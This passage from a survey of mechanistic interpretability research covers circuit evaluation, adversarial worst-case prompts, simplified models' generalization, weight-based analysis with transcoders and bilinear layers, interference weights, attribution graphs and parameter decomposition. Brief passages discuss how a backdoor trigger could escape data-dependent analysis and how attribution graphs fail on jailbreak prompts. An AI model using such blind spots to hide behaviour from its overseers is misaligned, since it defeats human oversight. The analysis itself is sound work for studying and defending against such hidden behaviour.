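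Which of two circuits scores better can also depend on the average used. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size by their average KL divergence from the full model and by how often they gave the full model's answer on new prompts. Among circuits from four automated methods, the two scores ranked the circuits in opposite orders in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Both scores rely on ablation, which gives the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive, so neither directly measures what the intact model does. The rate of disagreement also depends on the replacement values used in ablation. For edited versions of a circuit that compares years, it rose from 4.4% of pairs with values from other prompts to 53.4% with zeros.

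### Searching for the worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which a published circuit differs most from its model. They tested three circuits:

- The IOI circuit.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.
- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, which predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

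For each circuit, they drew 1,000 task prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and ran all one million pairs. In each run, the circuit processed the task prompt, while the connections outside it carried values from the replacement prompt. They computed the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. The evaluation is adversarial in that they reported the worst cases in a large sample. Some work on decomposing a network's weights goes further by choosing the ablations adversarially.

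For the IOI circuit, the mean KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's was 5.15, and the worst was 14.64. In the worst case, the input sentence has Sean giving a basketball to Tiffany, and the replacement values come from a sentence about three other people. The model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit predicts "them".

Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones. They did not test this explanation, but a breakdown of all the pairs by object confirmed that the highest divergences are especially high for kisses and necklaces. Both objects are common in the dataset, which has only eight objects, each appearing in about an eighth of the prompts. The circuit's behaviour with any other object is unknown. The researchers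 ask, for example, what would happen if Mary secretly planned to give someone an atomic bomb.

The greater-than circuit was much steadier, with a mean of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. Its worst cases are also easy to explain. A war that began in 1694 can end in only a few later years of that century, while a replacement prompt with the year 1601 allows almost any end year. Mixing the two changes the output a lot even if the circuit works as described.

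A large divergence does not always mean a wrong answer. The IOI circuit's first choice is the same name as the model's on two of its ten worst pairs, and the greater-than circuit agrees with its model on all ten of its worst pairs. A divergence above 13 is hard to reconcile with a shared first choice. The top-ranked of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257, so a shared first choice can add at most the natural logarithm of 50,257, about 10.8, to the divergence. The wrong answers are therefore better evidence against the IOI circuit than the absolute divergence values.

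### How many prompts a percentile needs

The maximum of a sample depends on luck, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how to bound a high percentile. Suppose x_p is the true p-th percentile of the divergence, with p written as a fraction. They sort n independent measurements and take one slightly further up the list than p, at position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a safety margin. This measurement is at least x_p with probability

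P(Y ≤ k − 1), where Y has a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p.

For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, 1,049 samples give 95% confidence. The position k is then 1,044, so the bound is the sixth-largest measurement. It is too low only if five or fewer samples reach the true 99th percentile. On average, about ten will, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5%. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. A standard general-purpose inequality would require 59,915 samples for the same guarantee.

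Each prompt appears in a thousand of the million pairs, so the pairs are not a million independent samples. Treating them as 1,000 samples gives about 93% confidence for the same percentile and margin. Bounding a higher percentile takes more samples. For example, bounding the 99.9th with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236. A percentile bound does not limit the maximum. Bounding the maximum over a large domain takes a proof, which verifiers can produce for circuits in some small networks.

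### Whether unrelated pairs exaggerate the failures

The original IOI experiments replaced the names but kept the place and the object. Pairing every prompt with every replacement changes the names, place and object at once, which could make a circuit look worse than it is. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore repeated the evaluation with a million pairs matched as in the original datasets.

| Circuit | Pairs | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
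|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Unrelated pairs inflate the averages by a factor of about 3 for the docstring circuit, 9 for IOI and 26 for greater-than. Some of the failures look like contamination from the replacement prompt. In seven of the ten worst mixed docstring pairs, the replacement values came from the same function, which has a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" for functions without that parameter.

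uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixed test by pointing out that the published IOI algorithm depends only on the names. If the explanation is complete, the object and the place shouldn't matter. This is a reasonable test of completeness, but it is harsher than the claim Wang and colleagues tested. They scored only the preference between two names, while the KL divergence also counts changes in the probability of words such as "the" and "them".

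Even under the fairer comparison, the IOI circuit sometimes differs greatly from the model, with the largest matched divergence more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the worst matched pairs listed, the model names the recipient but the circuit names the giver, so that, for example, Jacob gives a necklace to Jacob. Eight of the ten involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. These errors occur on prompts from the circuit's own task and concern the choice it is supposed to explain. The greater-than circuit has no comparable failures, so a circuit found on a narrow dataset can be reliable on that dataset. However, its average score alone would not have revealed this difference from the IOI circuit.

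### Prompts on which the circuit beats the model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the IOI prompt by adding a short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", before John gives Mary the drink. Both names then occur twice, so an algorithm that discards repeated names has nothing left to output. In another variant, Mary's name occurs three times. The researchers ran the model and the unchanged circuit on 200 prompts of each kind and defined faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

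| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary named twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary named three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On prompts that repeat both names, the circuit did better than the model it is meant to explain. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit could do the task would have counted this as a success. But the circuit fails as an explanation, because the model does worse on these prompts than on ordinary ones and the circuit doesn't. Wang and colleagues had already found that the model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones, but they had not run the circuit on them.

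Nainani and colleagues traced the cause to the ablation. In the original prompts only John's name is repeated, so the circuit connects only the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition. Testing the circuit involves ablating the connections it leaves out. When Mary's name is also repeated, the full model detects both repetitions, and some of its heads divide their attention between the two names. Because of the ablation, the circuit can detect only the second "John", so it always suppresses the wrong answer.

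Restoring the connections from the second "Mary" mostly repairs the circuit. Adding ten connections to the original 110 brings its logit difference to 1.621 and its faithfulness to 0.765. For three mentions of Mary, adding 20 connections gives a faithfulness of 0.778. Both repaired circuits use the same 26 heads as the original, and Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That conclusion is fair for the heads, but the original list of connections is wrong for the new prompts. No test on the original prompts could have revealed this, because Mary's name never occurs twice in them.

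### Simplified models outside their data

Instead of deleting components, researchers can simplify a model's activations, but here too the simplified model may match the original only on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer language models on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one that is still open. Its second layer does this by comparing a vector for the current position with a vector for each earlier position. The researchers simplified these vectors by keeping only their main directions of variation, computed from 1,000 training sequences.

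The simplified model, with only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

A different simplification, which forced the second layer to attend to a single earlier bracket instead of several, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model on every test except the one with nesting deeper than in the training data, where it was slightly more accurate. This kind of error is more worrying for safety because it makes the model look more dependable than it is.

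Friedman and colleagues think the main directions capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones. Coarse features are enough for familiar patterns. But a method that ranks directions by how much they vary will tend to drop a feature that varies little in the training data, even if that feature is essential on other inputs.

There was a similar gap in larger models trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for a head that helps copy words from earlier in the text. With that head simplified, the model kept 75% of its predictions for repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. There was no visible gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, so unfamiliar inputs don't always reveal a simplification's flaws. All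 these models are tiny, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time.

### Why a change in the inputs can expose an error

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves a general result about such failures. The paper is about prediction from tables of data, such as customer records, but its short proof also applies to circuits.

Let P be the original distribution of inputs. For a single input, let g be the loss of the simplified explanation minus the loss of the model it explains. Suppose the two have nearly equal average losses, so that E(g) ≥ −ε₀ under P for some small ε₀. Suppose also that there is a region A where the explanation does badly, so that the average of g within A is at least δ, with δ greater than ε₀. Now draw each input from P with probability 1 − λ, and from the part of P inside A with probability λ. The new average of g is at least

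−(1 − λ)ε₀ + λδ ≥ λδ − ε₀.

Setting λ = (Δ + ε₀)/δ makes the explanation worse than the model by at least Δ, for any positive Δ up to δ − ε₀.

For a circuit, the KL divergence from the full model can replace g. KL divergence is never negative, so ε₀ is zero and the new average is at least λδ. Suppose a circuit has a divergence of 8 on one prompt in 10,000 and matches the model exactly on the rest. Its average divergence is 0.0008, which looks excellent. If a tenth of the prompts came from the bad region instead, the average would be about 0.8.

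Li calls the necessary shift modest, and by one standard measure it is, because at most a fraction λ of the total probability moves. But in this example the bad prompts become about a thousand times as common. That is unlikely to happen by chance in ordinary traffic, though an attacker who has found one such prompt can cause it by sending more of them.

The theorem assumes that a region of error exists, but a simpler explanation need not have one. Deleting a neuron that outputs zero throughout the input domain simplifies the network without changing its behaviour there, so Li's claim that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs is too strong. A simplification can support a universal claim if someone proves that the deleted parts never affect the model's behaviour. The usual procedure for finding circuits provides no such proof, and the matched pairs for the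 IOI circuit already contain clear errors.

### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that, for one kind of variation in the inputs, a model uses the same mechanism throughout, so each dataset does not need its own explanation. The experiments used five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again. The model should produce the target word next.

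The task is the same in all five conditions, but the words differ in how common they are in the training text. Four conditions each use words from one frequency band, and the fifth mixes all four bands. Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits per model in each condition, 75 in all. Their method starts with the full network and removes connections whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold.

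The circuits looked specialized. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable, and it appeared in all five models. The low overlap within a band also shows how much a single extraction depends on chance.

To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started from the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition where they were found, so those found only with rare words, for example, did not help mainly with rare words. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.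 Activations were also interchangeable across bands. When a late activation was replaced with one from a prompt in another band, these models output the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Such a result could also mean that the tests are too weak to detect differences. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorized table, and confirmed by ablation that the two routes relied on different components. In these models, the connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other, so the tests can detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models also found that circuits with different connections were largely interchangeable.

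A difference in connections is therefore weak evidence of a difference in mechanism. A better test is to run each circuit on the other's inputs while ablating every connection outside the circuit being run. Many studies instead restore all the outgoing connections of any component that appears in the circuit. In the Pythia models, this more lenient test raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

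Word frequency may be an unusually easy kind of variation because the structure of the prompt stays fixed. Rai and colleagues varied the grammar, complexity or subject matter of prompts within a task and tested 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. For questions about which object is in a box, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

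Even the Pythia circuits are only partly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The main analysis also left out the rarest words, because too few were suitable. When two circuits from one of the four larger models ran on the same prompts, they agreed on which prompts they got right in only 78% to 93% of cases.

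## Connections read directly from the weights

Every circuit described so far came from running a model on prompts. For some kinds of layer, researchers can instead use the weights alone to calculate exactly how strongly one part of a network connects to another. Showing how that connection affects the network's behaviour requires further evidence.

### What an attention head looks for and what it copies

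A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector for each token. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. Besides attention heads, the layers include multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that two matrices are enough to describe an attention head.

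Let xᵢ be the vector at position i. To decide how much position i should attend to an earlier position j, the head computes a query W_Q xᵢ and a key W_K xⱼ. Their dot product, apart from a constant scaling, is the attention score:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head then multiplies each earlier vector by a value matrix W_V, averages the results using these shares, and multiplies by an output matrix W_O. Its output at position i is therefore

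hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ.

An attention head's four weight matrices affect its output only through two products. The QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines which tokens attend to which. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines how attending to a token affects the output.

In a model with one attention layer, no MLPs and no position information, each xⱼ depends only on the token at position j. The matrix W_E holds the vector for each token, and W_U converts a final vector into a raw score for each possible next token. Multiplying by these matrices turns W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V into lookup tables. The table W_Eᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)W_E gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and W_U(W_O W_V)W_E shows how attending to one token changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

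These tables can reveal mistakes before anyone sees the model make them. Suppose a head attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and helps complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The OV table depends only on the token attended to, which is "keep" in both cases, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

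They also estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. They judged this by whether the eigenvalues of a head's OV table are mostly positive. They caution that a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat, so the measure, though computed entirely from the weights, shows copying only on average over tokens.

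The tables do support some claims about all inputs. The shares Aᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to 1, so a head's effect on the score of a given next token is a weighted average of entries in the OV table. If the largest of those entries is 0.2, the head never adds more than 0.2 to that token's score on any input. Such bounds also help in proofs about small transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

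The actual effect depends on the rest of the text, because tokens compete for attention. Suppose an earlier "Ralph" has a score of 2 and three other tokens have scores of 0. Softmax gives "Ralph" 71% of the attention. Adding a token with a score of 6 reduces that share to below 2%, although the entries for "Ralph" in both tables are unchanged. A head can effectively turn itself off by attending to such a token, if doing so adds almost nothing to the output. Elhage and colleagues mention the competition in a footnote, but they describe all the parameters of these models as "contextualized and understandable". That is too strong, since nobody can tell what a score of 2 will do without knowing the competing scores.

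The vectors entering a second attention layer include the first layer's output, so the second layer's scores depend on where the first layer's heads attended. MLPs complicate the analysis further, but these toy models leave them out.

### One feature's effect on another

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, extended this approach to MLPs by replacing each one with a transcoder, a sparse substitute that learns to imitate it. Given the MLP's input x, the transcoder computes

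z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁ over a text corpus. The objective is the same as for a sparse autoencoder, except that a transcoder has to predict the layer's output instead of rebuilding the activations it was given.

Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. If feature i has activation zᵢ, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. A feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with eⱼ, so the direct contribution of i to j is

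zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ).

If the activation is 3 and the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. On another input the activation might be 0.5, which gives a contribution of 0.2, or zero, which gives none. Only the activation changes with the input in this formula, because the dot product comes from the transcoder's weights.

Sparse autoencoder features on either side of an MLP have no such fixed connection, because the MLP's response to a change depends on the rest of its input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt. From this experiment, a researcher can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. With fixed connections, a researcher can list every earlier feature that could contribute directly to the later one.

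The same calculation works for tokens. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding shows which tokens raise the feature's activation most. For one early feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

To test how much they could learn this way, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify features without reading any of the text that activated them. For one feature in a later layer, they followed the strongest connections back to early features for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years such as 1973. They guessed that the feature activates on semicolons inside citations, and the examples that activated it most did include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

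The guess was impressively specific, but it relied on data as well as the weights. The researchers used activations on strongly activating prompts to decide which connections to follow, and they checked the answer against top examples from the same dataset. In six of their case studies, they also hid the activations of first-layer features, because those features can reveal the words in the prompt.

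*Circuit Insights* automates part of this process with a method called WeightLens. It finds tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to a feature, then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature. This check is necessary because strong connections in the weights do not always hold across contexts. WeightLens cannot reliably describe features that depend on context.

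### Layers that can be read exactly

A transcoder only approximates an MLP. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the approximation by training models with a different kind of layer. A bilinear layer computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If wₐ and vₐ are row a of W and V, written as columns, then entry a of the output is (wₐ·x)(vₐ·x), which equals xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x. The output in any direction u is therefore a quadratic form:

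u·g(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₐ uₐwₐvₐᵀ.

Replacing Q with the average of Q and its transpose makes it symmetric without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors pᵢ of length 1, so

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(pᵢ·x)².

The simplest case is a layer that multiplies its two inputs. Its output x₁x₂ equals ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)². One eigenvector points along (1, 1) with eigenvalue ½, and the other along (1, −1) with eigenvalue −½. These eigenvectors and eigenvalues imply that the output is positive when the inputs have the same sign and negative when the signs differ.

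This rewriting is exact for every x, and it also bounds the error from simplifying the layer. Because the squares (pᵢ·x)² add up to at most ‖x‖², dropping every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is between −ε and ε changes the output by at most ε‖x‖². That is a claim about all inputs up to a given size. Friedman and colleagues had no such guarantee when they kept the directions that varied most in their training data, and their simplified model failed on new patterns.

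Pearce and colleagues applied the method to small classifiers of handwritten digits. For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and the leading eigenvectors looked like detectors for the top and bottom strokes. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In models trained without added noise, the eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edges. The researchers could see this sign of overfitting without running the model on any test images.

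A picture of an eigenvector can still be misread. The formula squares pᵢ·x, so a detector for a dark stroke on a light background responds just as strongly to the negative of that pattern. A researcher who looked only at ordinary digits might never notice this.

The main limitation is that the method requires a bilinear model. Pearce and colleagues solved an interpretability challenge to find the hidden rule behind a classifier's labels, but only after training a bilinear classifier on the same task. They found that bilinear layers perform as well as standard ones for equal training time and slightly worse for equal data. In language models, a bilinear layer's inputs come from attention and earlier layers, so the exact formula covers only one step. To interpret that step, they used sparse autoencoder features, which are learned from data. One circuit they found this way reverses the sentiment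 of the predicted next word after "not".

### What the fixed number leaves out

The connection of 0.4 in the earlier example is a fact about the transcoder, and about the original model only to the extent that the transcoder computes the same thing. The original output is TC(x) plus an error that varies with x, and there is no fixed connection for the error.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured how much these errors matter in a small 18-layer Anthropic model. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. When their largest transcoder replaced all the MLPs, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. They point out that even a transcoder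 with no error on its training data could compute a different function from the MLPs on other inputs.

Some transcoder features correspond closely to the model's own parts. In a case study of features for the word "red", *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) rebuilt the decoder vectors of two features from small sets of MLP neurons. Connections between such features have a firmer basis in the original weights, but someone has to check each one.

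Normalization also makes the effect of a fixed connection vary. Most transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its current size before each layer uses it. If unrelated content doubles that size, the contribution of 1.2 falls to 0.6, even with the same activation of 3 and dot product of 0.4. When one feature affects another through an attention head, the contribution also depends on the head's attention weight. The contribution is only one of the inputs that determine whether the later feature activates.

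### Connections the model never uses

Large connections can also be accidental. A language model represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, three directions spread evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two of their unit vectors is −0.5. A feature that writes along one direction therefore affects anything that reads from the others, even when this doesn't help the model. These unhelpful connections are called interference weights.

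Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear examples in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model should predict "E". The last token is "IN", and the largest direct connection from "IN" to any next token raises the probability of "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make the model's predictions on that data worse. Other parts of the model almost always outweigh it.

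A connection's size was a poor guide to whether it mattered. The largest connections made sense for a feature that activates on Chinese text, where they promoted pieces of Chinese characters, but not for one that activates mainly on French word endings, where they related to Arabic script.

Someone who read only the largest weights would misunderstand another feature, which activates on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive connections come from a token's position in the text, but Turner and colleagues found that a second route through attention nearly cancels the effect of position. The most useful direct connections were negative ones, which keep the feature from activating on other kinds of white space.

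One remedy is to weight each connection by how often it is used. If Vᵢⱼ is the fixed connection from feature i to feature j, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, Ameisen and colleagues compute

E(aᵢaⱼ) / E(aⱼ) × Vᵢⱼ,

where E is an average over a dataset. Suppose feature j has activation 2 on ten tokens, and feature i has activation 3 on five of them. A connection of 0.4 then gets a score of 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If i were active on all ten, the score would be 1.2, and if the two never occurred together, it would be zero.

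The adjusted connections are easier to interpret, but they now depend on the data. Ameisen and colleagues found that some extremely small connections received high scores because their features often occurred together. The score also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never occur together, so the score discards the connection between them.

This creates a dilemma for safety. Keeping every connection covers all inputs but includes many connections that seem meaningless. Removing connections that are unused on a particular dataset makes the weights more readable, but those connections may be used on other inputs. Suppose a backdoor's trigger activates a feature that is inactive on ordinary text. A score computed on ordinary text would be zero for every connection from that feature, including the one that causes the bad behaviour.

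Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, think that interference can probably be ignored when studying alignment, though they say this needs serious scrutiny. Their case is reasonable if the aim is to learn what training taught the model to do, but much weaker if the aim is to show that no input can produce some behaviour. They mention the hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and an attacker would have good reason to look for inputs that use interference weights.

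### Explaining one prompt at a time

Anthropic developed attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference. An attribution graph shows how a model produced one output on one prompt. Most features are inactive on a single prompt, so most of the accidental connections have no effect.

To build a graph, Ameisen and colleagues run the model on the prompt and replace its MLPs with transcoder features. They add back the transcoder's error at each step, and fix the attention shares and normalization factors at their values for that prompt. This local model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt. Each connection in the graph is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight that includes the fixed attention shares. They then remove the less important parts, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained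 by about 20%.

The error terms guarantee the exact match, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They tested the local model by changing features in both models. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers.

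The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several paths to the answer. Some features estimate the sum, while others compute the last digit of 6 + 9, which is 5. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, which confirms that they mattered on this prompt.

Errors can make a graph useless on unusual inputs. When the same model refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, the graph at the scrambled words was almost entirely transcoder error, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Jailbreaks are often unusual in this way, so the method can fail on the prompts that matter most for safety.

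Freezing attention causes a different problem. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that it copied the earlier "Sally" but not why it attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. For features a and b with directions fₐ and f_b, the contribution is

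zₐz_b × fₐᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)f_b.

Only the two activations change with the input, if normalization is held fixed. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles.

This method explains a head's attention scores but not the competition between them, so researchers still have to look for reasons why the head ignored other tokens. It also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. Transcoders provide fixed connections through MLPs, but Kamath and colleagues warn that with sparse autoencoders these connections may be specific to the prompt.

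Research in 2026 still relied on particular prompts or datasets. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) builds a separate graph for each prompt, again with frozen attention and its own error terms. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying attention heads, following earlier tools that show a unit's activity across a dataset. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which queries and keys interact into readable parts, but describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

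### From one prompt to many

Combining graphs from different prompts is difficult because similar behaviour can involve different features. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

They had more success with addition, where they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept the features active on at least ten of these prompts and found that most of the fixed connections between them made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for answers ending in 5.

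Because the researchers ran every sum, their plots of when each feature activates are complete for this domain. The plots also revealed mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, the researchers had labeled a feature for "6 + 9" as one for any sum ending in 5. The map of connections is less complete than the plots because it leaves out rarely active features and any influence that passes through attention.

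Turner and colleagues tried to remove interference from their tiny model for text in general. The model has about 331 million connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs when they are all written out. They ranked these connections by their average effect on the model's predictions over 537 million tokens. Removing the weakest 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. Removing the weakest 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

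That still leaves about 50 million connections, many times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, 47.6% of connections improved predictions on average, so a better ranking would probably not help much. The small increase in loss is also only an average over text like the training data.

Training can instead produce models with fewer connections from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which most weights are zero. Turner and colleagues note that this reduces capability somewhat, and that a replication by Drori found small, readable circuits that did not always reflect what the model was computing. The original tests also used mean ablation over the training data, so the evidence for a circuit still depends on a dataset.

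Turner and colleagues think the best hope is to find different units in which the model needs far fewer connections. One way to look for such units is parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights instead of the activations, though Turner and colleagues expect interference between its parts as well.

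## Splitting weights into parts and testing them with adversarial ablation

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts and tests which parts are unnecessary on each input. This test is stricter than the usual ablation test for a circuit, which only requires the circuit to work when everything outside it is removed. In parameter decomposition, the output should stay nearly the same no matter which of the unnecessary parts are removed.

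Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach. They wanted the parts to add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and they wanted the network to need as few of them as possible on any one input. Each part was as large as the whole network, so a hundred parts took about a hundred times the memory. They also estimated importance from gradients, which can be misleading, and had to choose in advance how many parts to keep. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, switched to much smaller parts and random ablations. Both papers studied only toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible and applied the method to a small language model.

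### Rank-one parts

A weight matrix W turns an activation vector a into another vector, Wa. A rank-one part is a matrix of the form uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. It turns a into (v·a)u, so its output depends only on v·a and is always a multiple of u. For example, with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), the part turns (3, 5) into (0, 6). It turns (0, 5) into (0, 0), so deleting it would not change the output of W on that input.

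The decomposition writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the parts leave out. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, because networks can pack many computations into a small space. This equation holds for every input, but only because Δ makes up any difference. Completely random parts would satisfy it too, so the explanation has to come from knowing which parts matter when.

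### Which parts an input needs

A second neural network, the importance network, looks at the model's activations and predicts a number g between 0 and 1 for each part at each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the part at full strength, and a value of 0 means that it doesn't need the part at all. The test then multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g = 1, then m = 1 whatever r is. If g = 0, then m = r, so the part can be absent, fully present or anything in between. With g = 0.6 and r = 0.5, m is 0.8. The leftover Δ always has an importance of 0.

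Let W′(r) be the weights after this multiplication, where r now stands for a whole list of values, one for each part at each token. The requirement is that

f(x; W′(r)) ≈ f(x; W) for every r with entries between 0 and 1,

where f is the model's output on input x. Training adjusts the parts and the importance network together to keep the KL divergence between the two outputs small. It also pushes g towards 0, since otherwise the importance network could meet the requirement by marking every part as necessary. Another penalty discourages parts that matter on a great many inputs, because such parts tend to mix unrelated computations.

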